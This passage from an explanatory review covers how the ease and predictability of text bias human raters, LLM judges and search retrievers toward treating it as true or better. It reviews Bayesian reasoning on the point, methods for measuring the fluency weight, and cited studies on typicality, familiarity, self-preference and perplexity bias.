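For people to learn that ease signals truth, true statements must feel easier to them than false ones. *Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) tested this in five experiments with 712 participants. People rated true statements as easier to read than false ones, and correct sums as easier to read or listen to than incorrect ones. In one experiment, the difference did not depend on how familiar the statements were. But when participants did not know whether a statement was true, true statements felt no easier than false ones, so how easy a statement felt depended on whether people believed it.

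This makes the defence of fluency partly circular. Suppose a rater believes the lightning proverb. It feels easy because they believe it, so if they take the ease as evidence, they count their own belief twice. They also come to trust ease more in general, because another statement that felt easy seems to have been true. Nothing in this process reveals the mistake unless someone corrects the rater.

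This circular use of ease as a cue to truth does no harm when the rater's beliefs are right, but the rater then hardly needs the cue. When the rater holds a false belief, ease points to the wrong answer. A cue would be most useful when the rater has no belief either way, but the results of Nahon and colleagues suggest that ease may then carry no information about truth. Ease that comes from repetition could still carry some if the rater has seen the true version of a claim more often than the false one.

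### The calculation for smooth and awkward text

Bayes' theorem also shows how the value of smoothness as evidence of truth depends on where a text comes from. The following three cases use invented numbers. In each case, half of all statements are true, and every statement is either smooth or awkward.

| Case | True statements that are smooth | False statements that are smooth | Chance that a smooth statement is true | Chance that an awkward statement is true |
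|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth comes out smoother | 70% | 40% | 64% | 33% |
| Writer makes everything smooth | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly smooth falsehoods get through | 80% | 95% | 46% | 80% |

In the first case, 70 of 100 true statements and 40 of 100 false ones are smooth, so 64 per cent of the smooth statements are true (70 out of 110). In the second, smoothness is so common among both true and false statements that it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. In the third, smoothness is slight evidence against a statement and awkwardness is strong evidence for it, because few false statements that reach the reader are awkward.

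The contrast is sharper when a rater compares a smooth answer with an awkward one and knows that exactly one of them is true. If the smoothness of each answer is independent of the other's, the odds that the smooth one is true are

[P(smooth | true) × P(awkward | false)] / [P(smooth | false) × P(awkward | true)]

This gives the smooth answer a 78 per cent chance of being the true one in the first case, 50 per cent in the second and 17 per cent in the third. On the log-odds scale, f, the points a grader gives for ease, should then be about 1.25 in the first case, zero in the second and −1.56 in the third. A rater who learned to trust smooth text in the first case and gave it the same weight in the third would do worse than chance on pairs they knew nothing about.

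### Text by people, by models and after selection

Ordinary human writing probably resembles the first case to some degree. Someone who understands a subject can often explain it more clearly, and someone inventing an explanation may contradict themselves. But experts also write badly, and people repeat common myths in familiar phrases. Editing further weakens the connection between fluency and truth, since a good copy editor improves a mistaken author's sentences as much as a correct author's.

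A language model learns to produce probable wording whatever it is asserting, so its false answers need not be any less fluent than its true ones. Similarly, when a person asks a model to polish a draft, the result can read smoothly whether or not its claims are true. Errors may still be detectable if they lead the model into contradictions, but a reader has to check the content to notice those.

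Text that a reviewer has approved can end up in the third case even if smoothness and truth were unrelated beforehand. Suppose that 80 of 100 true answers and 80 of 100 false ones are smooth. The reviewer approves all the true answers but catches errors more easily in awkward prose, so 38 of the smooth false answers get through and only 2 of the awkward ones. Among the approved answers, 95 per cent of the false ones are smooth, compared with 80 per cent of the true ones.

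The review is still useful, because 71 per cent of the 140 approved answers are true, up from half. But only 68 per cent of the smooth ones are true, compared with 91 per cent of the awkward ones. By Reber and Unkelbach's standard, a reader would be justified in trusting the smooth answers, because more than half of them are true. The standard does not account for the fact that smoothness is now a reason for extra doubt.

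Selection does not always have this effect. If reviewers approve smooth answers whether or not they are true, both true and false answers become smoother, which is the second case. The third case arises only if reviewers catch some errors, and catch more in awkward text than in smooth text. RLHF can shift a model's writing in the same direction when it rewards approved answers.

### A model's probabilities and truth

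A model judge that prefers predictable text relies on a cue much like the one Reber and Unkelbach defend. A base model's probabilities depend heavily on which claims appear in its training text and how often, so the argument about the pyramid's height also applies here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of the sentences giving the height have the right figure, and the other 40 per cent are spread evenly over 20 wrong ones. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the right figure a probability of 0.6 and each wrong figure 0.02, so its most probable answer would be true even though the text contained many errors.

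When a misconception is common, many writers make the same error. If 70 per cent of the sentences about lightning striking twice repeat the proverb and 30 per cent correct it, the same model would give the false answer a higher probability. Training on more text with the same mixture would not help, because the model would only learn the 70 per cent more exactly. Context can help, since a passage that begins like a meteorology textbook makes the correction more likely.

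Perplexity is an even poorer guide, because it combines the probability of a claim with the probability of its wording. The awkward lightning answer would have a high perplexity even if the model gave the underlying fact a high probability. To separate the two, a tester can compare sentences that differ only in the claim, such as "Lightning can strike the same place twice" and "Lightning cannot strike the same place twice", and count how often the model gives the true version a higher probability. The tester should report results for misconceptions separately from those for ordinary facts, since a high average could hide failure on the misconceptions. The tester should also run the test on the model that will do the judging, because training a base model to be an assistant changes its probabilities.

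Human raters are also most likely to find a false answer familiar when it states a misconception. People and models learn misconceptions from much the same writing, so when a human rater and a model judge both prefer the proverb, their agreement adds little evidence that it is true.

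## Measuring the effect in human raters

A rating project can run a small experiment to estimate c and f, the points a rater gives for correctness and for ease. It can't take them from the psychology experiments because it needs values that hold for its own raters and kind of question.

### The four-version test

The tester picks questions with settled answers and writes four versions of an answer to each, covering every combination of true or false and smooth or awkward. For the lightning question they might be:

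| | Smooth | Awkward |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes. Lightning often strikes the same place twice. | Yes. Striking twice of the one place by lightning often occurs. |
| False | No. Lightning never strikes the same place twice. | No. Striking twice of the one place by lightning never occurs. |

Raters then choose between a true answer and a false one. The true answer reads more smoothly in half of the comparisons and less smoothly in the other half. The tester records how often raters choose the true answer in each half.

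Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the true answer leads by c + f points when it is smoother and by c − f when it is rougher. A win rate p corresponds to a lead of ln(p / (1 − p)), its log-odds. Adding and subtracting the two leads gives

c = (lead when smoother + lead when rougher) / 2

f = (lead when smoother − lead when rougher) / 2

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose the true answer 90 per cent of the time when it is the smoother one and 60 per cent when it is the rougher one. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Their average, about 1.30, is c, the sensitivity to truth. Half their difference, about 0.90, is f, the fluency weight.

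Neither average accuracy nor the fluency weight is enough alone. The raters in the example picked the true answer 75 per cent of the time overall, but so would raters with a c of 1.10 and an f of zero, who are right equally often whichever answer is smoother. Knowing the fluency weight isn't enough to predict which answer raters will usually pick, because that also depends on c. When f is 0.90 and the true answer is rougher, raters still pick it 89 per cent of the time if c is 3, but only 38 per cent of the time if c is 0.4.

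With 200 comparisons in each half, the 95 per cent interval for f in the example runs from about 0.63 to 1.17. This assumes that the verdicts are independent. Verdicts from the same rater or on the same question tend to be similar, so the real interval would be wider. Adding questions usually narrows the interval more than collecting extra votes on the same ones.

It also helps to add some comparisons in which both answers are smooth or both are awkward. If the effects of truth and ease simply add up, the true answer should win about 79 per cent of the time in either case. If it instead won 70 per cent of the smooth pairs and 85 per cent of the awkward ones, raters would be missing more errors in smooth text, which is a different fault from favouring smoothness itself. The two main win rates can't show this difference because they give only the average c across the two wordings.

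### Keeping the versions comparable

If the smooth versions also sound more confident or run longer, f will include the effects of tone and length. Polishing a draft with a language model is a convenient way to produce smooth versions, but it can change the tone. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers found scientific texts more credible and convincing after AI models had passed them along, whether the original was hedged or assertive. Hedged language also became more assertive in the process, so the gain in credibility can't be attributed to smoothness.

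*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes a way to check whether two texts sound equally confident. Participants saw two texts making the same claim, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They marked on a five-point scale which text communicated the claim more confidently. A tester can use the same procedure to compare the smooth and awkward versions of each claim, and rewrite any pair that clearly differs in confidence.

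Human readers should also confirm that the smooth versions are easier to read, because automatic readability scores are a weak substitute for their judgment. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared such scores with human judgments on five datasets and found that measures based on language models did better than traditional formulas, but the best correlations reached only 0.73.

Each rater should see a question only once, since a second version would repeat a claim and repetition makes claims seem truer. The tester should also randomise which answer appears first. If raters are asked which answer is true, any f above zero is an error, at least where ease carries no information about truth, but if they are asked which answer is better, some reward for clarity is legitimate. A project that collects general preferences could run the test with both questions and compare the two values of f.

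Raters already know the claim in the lightning proverb, so it may seem familiar even in awkward wording. That familiarity makes raters more likely to choose the false answer in both halves of the test, which lowers c, while f mostly reflects the wording. A study should therefore report results for misconceptions and unfamiliar falsehoods separately.

### Estimating the preference from existing ratings

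Many developers already hold thousands of ratings, and Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for a preference for predictable text in data of this kind. They assume that the reward a rater gives to answer y for prompt x has the form

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log p(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, p(y | x) is the probability a base model gives it, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The weight α measures typicality bias, which is raters' preference, among equally correct answers, for text that is more probable under a base model. If two answers to the same prompt are equally good, their scores differ by α times the difference in their log probabilities, so fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the raters' choices gives an estimate of α.

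Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they tested whether the answer with the higher log probability per token under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated strength of this tendency, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

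The average log probability per token is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so if one answer has half the perplexity of the other, an α of 0.57 predicts that raters will find it more helpful about 60 per cent of the time, and an α of 0.65 predicts 61 per cent. When the gap between two answers is one standard deviation for this dataset, the more predictable answer leads by 0.35 points with Llama and 0.39 with GLM, which is the closest these data come to a fluency weight.

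The preference remained when Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness. The estimates of α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49, but the effect of a one-standard-deviation gap rose to about 0.6 points because answers in the larger set differed more in predictability.

α should not be read as the size of a bias about truth, because the outcome was helpfulness, which clarity can legitimately raise. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality, and the analysis did not adjust for relevance, completeness or length, any of which could correlate with predictability. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the likelihood range, and that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. Raters who marked down incoherent answers would therefore produce a positive α even if they had no preference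 for typical wording.

People also supplied the correctness ratings, so ease may have biased those too. If ease inflates a rater's judgment of correctness, then when a smooth answer and an awkward one have the same rating, the smooth one is probably less correct. Matching on the rating would then hide part of the bias. α could also overstate the bias, because two answers with the same rating can still differ in accuracy. If the more accurate one tends to be more predictable, α will include some of the raters' preference for accuracy.

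Log probability is also only a rough proxy for ease. The equation uses the log probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens, while the fit used the average per token. For a 200-token answer the sum is 200 times the average, so 0.57 can't be used directly in the equation. The difference matters most for predictions about how α changes a trained model.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four preference datasets with five base models, which gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because they did not match the pairs on correctness and the better answer may simply have been more probable. The preferences in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4.

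### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone and vocabulary affect the errors that raters notice. They gave five language models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers, who were told to check on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained factual errors. The researchers annotated 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

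| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The authoritative answers contained more errors than the cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported fewer in them. Crowdworkers reported errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate for authoritative answers and at more than half of it for cautious ones. The models date from 2023 and made many more mistakes than current ones, so these rates don't describe current models. The answers also differed in more than tone, a weakness that a new study could avoid. Each instruction produced a new answer with its own claims and errors, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong.

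This part of the experiment tests the effect of tone. The comparison of simple with complex language comes closer to testing ease of processing, and the crowdworkers' error rates hardly differed between the two. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers was wider for simple language (20 points, compared with 14 for complex language), as a fluency effect would predict. But simple answers also came across as less assertive, so this comparison doesn't fully separate ease from tone.

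When another group of raters scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, the pattern was the opposite, and more complex answers did slightly better. Across all answers, quality correlated with perceived complexity at 0.53 and with assertiveness at 0.68. Perhaps raters take technical vocabulary as a sign of expertise. Whatever the reason, a project can't assume that its raters always prefer the easier text.

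Tone can affect reliance even when people have no answer to evaluate. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed participants difficult geography questions with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. The study recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese, and all of them also did the task in English. They relied on strongly worded openings 55 per cent of the time in French, 62 per cent in German, 66 per cent in English and 79 per cent in Japanese.

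Nobody saw the rest of the reply, so the experiment isolates the effect of confidence well but does not measure sensitivity to truth. Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones. If raters prefer a smooth, plain version to an awkward one with a single "I think", ease of processing may therefore not be the reason.

Checks on an answer's tone need readers of its language. In Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, between 7 and 10 readers in each of seven languages estimated how sure a model seemed of its answer. Japanese readers attributed less confidence to the strongest phrases than most other groups did. Yet the Japanese speakers in the reliance study relied on strong wording more than any other group, so how sure an answer sounds and how readily people act on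 it evidently need separate study.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied both stated confidence and length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Across their experiments, 301 people judged the probability that a model's answer was correct, using only its explanation. Each person saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions from academic subjects or short trivia questions. In the experiments on style, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third kind stated only the answer and how sure the model was.

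People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and they found moderate evidence for no effect.

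These people rated one answer at a time, and length raised their confidence in both true and false answers. In a side-by-side comparison, this boost would cancel out if both answers were equally long, and would otherwise favour the longer one. A fluency weight above zero would produce the same pattern, but the cause here is length, and a long explanation may even be harder to read than a short one.

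### The experiments closest to the test

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, tested whether people rate a translation higher for being easy to read or for being faithful to the source. They showed 306 people an English text beside what appeared to be the same text translated into Chinese and back. Some participants saw a version that a model had written to be easy to read, and the others saw that version after a researcher had restored lost content. Participants rated the quality of the version they saw against the original on a seven-point scale.

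For simple stories, the faithful version scored 0.58 points higher than the easy one (g = 0.57). For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the two versions scored almost the same, although the easy one had kept far less of the original's content. Participants may not have understood the original well enough to notice what was missing, or they may have noticed but given the easy version enough credit for readability to make up for it. The ratings show only the difference between c and f, and a difference of zero fits both explanations. Including an unfaithful version that was hard to read would have helped distinguish them. Mao and colleagues also collected ratings of the two versions in different periods, so participants were not randomly assigned to a version. The study tests fidelity, and a faithful translation of a false statement is still false, so the results provide little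 evidence about judgments of truth.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) found that its 81 participants gave fluent fabricated text an average score of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference well within the range of chance. This suggests that c is low for fluent text, though a sample of this size could miss a modest difference. The paper doesn't estimate f, which would require awkward versions of the same claims.

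*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) includes three of the four versions. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions correctly, with factual errors, or in the style of an English learner who makes grammatical mistakes, and edited the answers by hand where needed. They produced each kind at about 100 and 50 words. The raters were 377 crowdworkers and 20 people whom they call experts, and they chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. The experts all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

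Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct with grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

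Dividing an Elo difference by 174 puts it on the log-odds scale. Among well-written answers, being correct raised the log-odds of winning by 0.38 with the crowdworkers and 1.55 with the experts. Among correct answers, good grammar raised them by 0.44 and 0.31. The two groups thus differed much more in how they treated factual errors than in how they treated grammatical ones. The crowdworkers' f was slightly larger than their c, and the ratings imply that a correct answer with bad grammar would beat a well-written one with major errors 49 per cent of the time with the crowdworkers and 78 per cent with the experts.

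Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating more than bad grammar did in both groups. If the awkward answers had also been short, the combined penalty would have made both groups appear to weight fluency very heavily.

In a second round, Wu and Aji asked raters to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Grammatical mistakes still lowered the accuracy ratings of correct answers, from 1056 to 1015 with crowdworkers and from 1180 to 1076 with experts. So raters considered the same kind of answer less accurate when it was badly written, in addition to preferring better prose. The expert figures are quite uncertain in both rounds, and those from the first round come from only 200 comparisons.

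However, bad grammar does more than make a text harder to read. It can also obscure the meaning, and a reader may reasonably suspect that a careless writer also got facts wrong. The study also had no answers that were both false and ungrammatical, so the estimates of f above come only from correct answers. Awkwardness might affect the ratings of false answers differently.

No published experiment appears to have taken model answers known to be true or false and varied only how easy they are to read, keeping tone and length constant. Such a study would need awkward versions that are grammatical and unambiguous but hard to follow, for instance because of long sentences or unusual word order. Until someone runs it, a project would have to measure for itself how much fluency affects its ratings.

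## Measuring the preference of model judges for predictable text

The four-version test also works on a model judge, and it needs fewer comparisons. A judge that answers "A" or "B" gives each letter a probability, so a tester can compute its log-odds from a single comparison but has to estimate a human rater's from many votes. Most published studies are less controlled. They take existing answers, measure how predictable each one is to a model, and check whether judges prefer the predictable ones. These studies are meant to detect familiarity bias, a model judge's preference for text with low perplexity when quality is equal.

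### The procedure

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a procedure that needs pairs of answers, human verdicts on them, and a judge whose token probabilities the tester can read:

1. Give the judge the question followed by each answer, and compute the perplexity of the answer.
2. Ask the judge which answer is better, once in each order, and average the two results.
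3. Group the pairs by the difference in perplexity between answers A and B, and calculate how often the judge chose A in each group.
4. Calculate how often people chose A in the same groups.

Human verdicts are needed for comparison because predictable answers may be better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answer A has half the perplexity of answer B in one group of pairs, and that people choose A 60 per cent of the time and the judge chooses it 70 per cent of the time. The log-odds of choosing A are 0.41 for people and 0.85 for the judge, so the judge's preference for the more predictable answer is stronger by about 0.44.

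That figure captures only part of the judge's fluency weight, because the comparison subtracts the human raters' own typicality bias. A judge misled by the lightning proverb as often as people are would appear unbiased. For questions with settled answers, a tester can avoid this problem by comparing equally correct answers instead of relying on human votes.

Regression is an alternative to grouping. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* fits the equation

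probability of choosing x = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + d × (log length of x − log length of y)

where surprise is the natural logarithm of perplexity. A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable text when length is held fixed.

### Sources of error

Perplexity can mislead if the tester scores an answer without its question. The first few words are then very hard to predict, so their surprise is high, and a short answer has few later words to bring the average down. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, the one-word story "Silence" had a surprise of 6.2 when scored alone, a perplexity of about 490. The remedy was to put the writing prompt before every story and average the surprise over the story's tokens only.

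The equation above includes length because length can also affect the verdict. If longer answers are more predictable on average and a judge tends to pick longer answers, its preference for length will look like a preference for predictability.

Order effects can be larger than either. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare pairs of answers in both orders, and the winner changed with the order in 55.4 per cent of cases. For a judge based on Gemma 2, the rate was 78.8 per cent. Random indecision can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Gemma's rate fits a judge that picks whichever answer comes first about 88 per cent of the time.

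Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders of a pair cancels any preference for a position, but it also turns the pair into a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order. A judge whose verdicts often change this way will therefore show little preference for predictable text, even if it has one.

A judge that can't do the task still produces probabilities, so the tester should first check that the judge can do it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* includes such a check, in which judges compared stories with copies whose words were in random order. Every judge chose the intact story at least 88 per cent of the time when asked which was "better", but one judge chose the scrambled copy 87 per cent of the time when asked which was "more creative".

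Developers of closed models often do not reveal the probabilities needed to compute perplexity. A tester can use another model's perplexity instead, but that measures how predictable the text is to the other model, which can differ greatly from how predictable it is to the judge. In Awuni and colleagues' data, answers from a judge's own model family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, and answers from other families had a perplexity of about 4.

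### Evidence from existing answers

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, introduced the term familiarity bias for model judges. They took the idea from the psychologist Robert Zajonc's work on mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after encountering them. Their material was SummEval, a set of 100 news articles, each with 16 machine-written summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They had GPT-4 rate the same summaries and compared the average perplexity of those with low and high ratings:

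| Quality | Rated 2 by GPT-4 | Rated 5 by GPT-4 | Rated 2 by experts | Rated 5 by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency with the article's facts | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

GPT-4 and the experts both gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries. The gap between them was largest for coherence, where perplexity fell by 2.8 points from the lower rating to the higher for GPT-4 and by 0.4 points for the experts. For factual consistency, the quality closest to truth, it fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.0 for the experts.

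GPT-4 also tended to give higher ratings to summaries of more predictable articles. The summaries it rated 5 for coherence came from articles with an average perplexity of 6.5, compared with 8.3 for those it rated 2. The experts' ratings showed no such pattern. A summary is not worse because its article is hard to predict, so this is better evidence of bias than the table.

The study has two weaknesses. The perplexities came from an older model, text-davinci-003, so they do not measure how predictable the text was to GPT-4. The averages also depend on how often each grader gives each score. If GPT-4 gives fives less often than the experts do, the texts it gives fives will be a more extreme group even if predictability affects its scores no more than theirs.

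Wataoka and colleagues first measured self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. They had eight models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people had already voted. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5 per cent of the pairs in which they preferred GPT-4's answer (1,852 of 1,960), but in only 42.4 per cent of those in which they preferred the other model's answer (118 of 278). The difference between these rates, 0.52, is GPT-4's bias score, the highest of the eight.

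Mistakes in the human votes could account for part of this score. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 per cent of these pairs, so most mistaken votes would have gone against GPT-4. If people had chosen the worse answer 5 per cent of the time, a judge that always chose the better one would have scored about 0.36.

To explain self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues then compared verdicts with perplexity. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because they could not obtain their perplexities, so the analysis does not cover the model with the strongest bias. Of the six open models left, four favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. For these four, the pattern was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, so the researchers concluded that predictability mattered and authorship did not. They later added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, whose verdicts also followed perplexity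 more closely than people's did.

One of the four, oasst-pythia-12b, does not fit this explanation. It favoured low perplexity more than people did, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative. Text a model wrote usually has low perplexity for that model, so if predictability were the whole explanation, oasst-pythia-12b should have overrated its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether newer models prefer answers from their own model family. No judge graded its own answers, but each gave more support to its family's answers than other judges gave to the same answers, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Adding each answer's advantage in predictability to the regression reduced this effect by 61 per cent. They call the reduction descriptive because something else about a family's answers could make them both predictable and attractive to a related judge.

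In the same regression, an advantage of one standard deviation in predictability raised an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.144, which would turn an even contest into a win rate of 54 per cent. Zhang and colleagues estimated a larger effect for human raters, at 0.35 to 0.39. But the difference does not show that the judges were less biased than people, because more than half of the judges' pairs had become ties and the two analyses adjusted for different aspects of quality.

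### A causal test in search systems

In all these studies, predictable text tends to do better, but this doesn't show that predictability is the cause. The most direct attempt to test this comes from research on search systems. A retriever is the part of a search system that scores how relevant each document is to a query, and many retrievers are language models trained further for this purpose. Researchers had noticed that retrievers often ranked a passage higher after a language model had rewritten it without changing its meaning.

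Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, first had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's word choice is. Lower temperatures gave more predictable text, which a retriever called ANCE scored as more relevant. The correlation between average perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets. But rewriting can also change a document's content slightly, which might affect its score.

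To deal with this, they used a two-stage regression with an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts the suspected cause without otherwise affecting the outcome. Their instrument was whether a person or a model had written the document. The first stage predicts perplexity from the author, and the second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. With only two kinds of author, the method amounts to a division:

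effect of perplexity = (average score of rewritten documents − average score of originals) / (average perplexity of rewritten documents − average perplexity of originals)

If rewriting lowered average perplexity from 10 to 6 and raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.74, the estimated effect would be −0.01 per point of perplexity. Wang and colleagues made 18 such estimates, for six retrievers on three datasets. Sixteen were negative, and ten of those were statistically significant. The two positive estimates were not significant.

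This method attributes the whole effect of rewriting on the score to perplexity. That is valid only if rewriting affects the score through perplexity alone, which is doubtful. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found that model-written passages also use more specific vocabulary and are often shorter. Lengthening the model-written passages did not reverse the retrievers' preference, so length is not the whole explanation, but other differences remain.

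Wang and colleagues also proposed a reason for the effect. Retrievers based on models such as BERT first learn to fill in missing words and then learn to match documents with queries. Each kind of training has a gradient, which describes how its loss changes as the model's internal representation of a document changes. Under certain assumptions, they proved that

gradient of the retrieval loss = K × gradient of the word-prediction loss

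where the multiplication is element by element and every entry of K is positive. A small change that makes every token of a relevant document easier to predict would then also raise its relevance score. It would follow that retrievers better at predicting words are both more accurate and more biased.

The proof replaces a standard nonlinear step with a linear one. It also assumes that the averaged representations of a query and a relevant document point in the same direction, that the matrix that converts representations back into words is semi-orthogonal, and that training for search preserves the correspondence between representations and words.

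In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested the role of perplexity by reattaching a word-prediction layer to trained retrievers. The resulting perplexities agreed with relevance about as often as chance. They also found no consistent preference for model-written text in retrievers that had not yet been trained on relevance labels. One of these, Contriever, favoured human text by 19.9 and 17.7 on the bias scores for two datasets. After training on MS MARCO, a large set of queries with passages labelled as relevant, it favoured model-written text by 25.5 and 22.6.

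Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for that change. In MS MARCO, the passages labelled relevant have lower perplexity on average than the rest of the collection, so a retriever can learn that predictable text tends to be relevant. It then scores model-written text higher for the same reason. However, across 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was only −0.02 to −0.03. Most of the variation in those scores presumably reflects the topic, so a weak effect could still determine which of two versions of a passage scores higher.

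These results suggest that the preference for predictable text depends on the examples used in training and is not inherent to every language model. The same may be true of judges, but the retriever results are only indirect evidence of this. A retriever scores a document by comparing two lists of numbers, while a model judge takes both answers as input and outputs a verdict.

Wang and colleagues used their estimate to correct the scores:

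corrected score = original score − (estimated effect × perplexity)

Because the estimated effect is usually negative, the correction gives extra points to less predictable documents. They estimated it from 128 examples in one dataset, DL19, and applied it to all three. The results below use a bias score that is negative when rankings favour model-written text:

| Retriever and dataset | Bias before | Bias after |
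|---|---|---|
| BERT on DL19 | −23.7 | +5.9 |
| ANCE on DL19 | −21.0 | +35.0 |
| coCondenser on TREC-COVID | −68.0 | −45.4 |
| BERT on SCIDOCS | −2.9 | +29.2 |

The correction removed most of the bias in some cases, but in others it left much of the bias or created a larger one in favour of human text. Accuracy usually fell by less than two points, although BERT lost nearly eight on TREC-COVID. A similar correction to a judge's scores would carry the same risk and would also penalise answers that are predictable because they are clear or correct.

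### How much perplexity explains

Answers in less common languages are usually harder for a model to predict, so judges' preference for English gives one measure of how much perplexity can explain. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave judges a right and a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, one in English and the other in one of 14 languages. When the question was in English, most judges tended to favour the English answer whether or not it was correct, even though they had been told to ignore the language.

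For M-Prometheus-14B, a model built to judge in many languages, the difference in log perplexity had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference, and so accounted for roughly 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in its preferences. Adding the language to the regression explained more of the variation, especially for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, but added much less for Chinese.

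Zhou and colleagues measured perplexity in a way that limits what their result can show about smooth wording. They asked the judge to answer each question, had GPT-4.1 rewrite the right and wrong answers in the style of that reply, and computed perplexity over the essential words only. This prevents an answer from looking surprising merely because its phrasing differs from the judge's own. But it also removes much of the stylistic variation that a fluency test needs, and the text they scored differed slightly from the text the judge had read. They acknowledge that such noise could make perplexity look less important and language more important than they are.

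*Is the Judge Its Twin?* tests whether training a model to be an assistant makes it prefer predictable text. It follows two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through later stages of training. The model from each stage wrote very short stories and then compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

Training made the stories more predictable. Stories by trained OLMo-2 models had 7 to 9 per cent lower surprisal per token than those by the base model, as measured by a model from the other family. For Zephyr the reduction was 24 to 25 per cent, which means perplexity fell from about 8.2 to 4.9.

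When the judges were asked which story was better, their preference for the more predictable one hardly changed with training, and no judge's estimated preference grew by even one percentage point. The data are compatible with somewhat larger changes, up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. The OLMo-2 base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, but the Zephyr base model did not.

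Each pair combined stories from two stages of training, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to distinguish from a preference for stories from a particular stage. The study therefore included attempts to have a single model write pairs of stories that differed only in predictability. Telling the model to write something improbable did not make its stories less predictable. Raising the temperature did, but it also made them less coherent. In one such story, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. Choosing the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories also yielded some that made no sense.

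Raising the temperature is a poor way to produce awkward answers for testing a judge, because the judge may reject them for being nonsense. The finding that training barely changed the judges' preferences is limited to small models and to fiction, where no answer is true or false.

### Repetition and models' truth ratings

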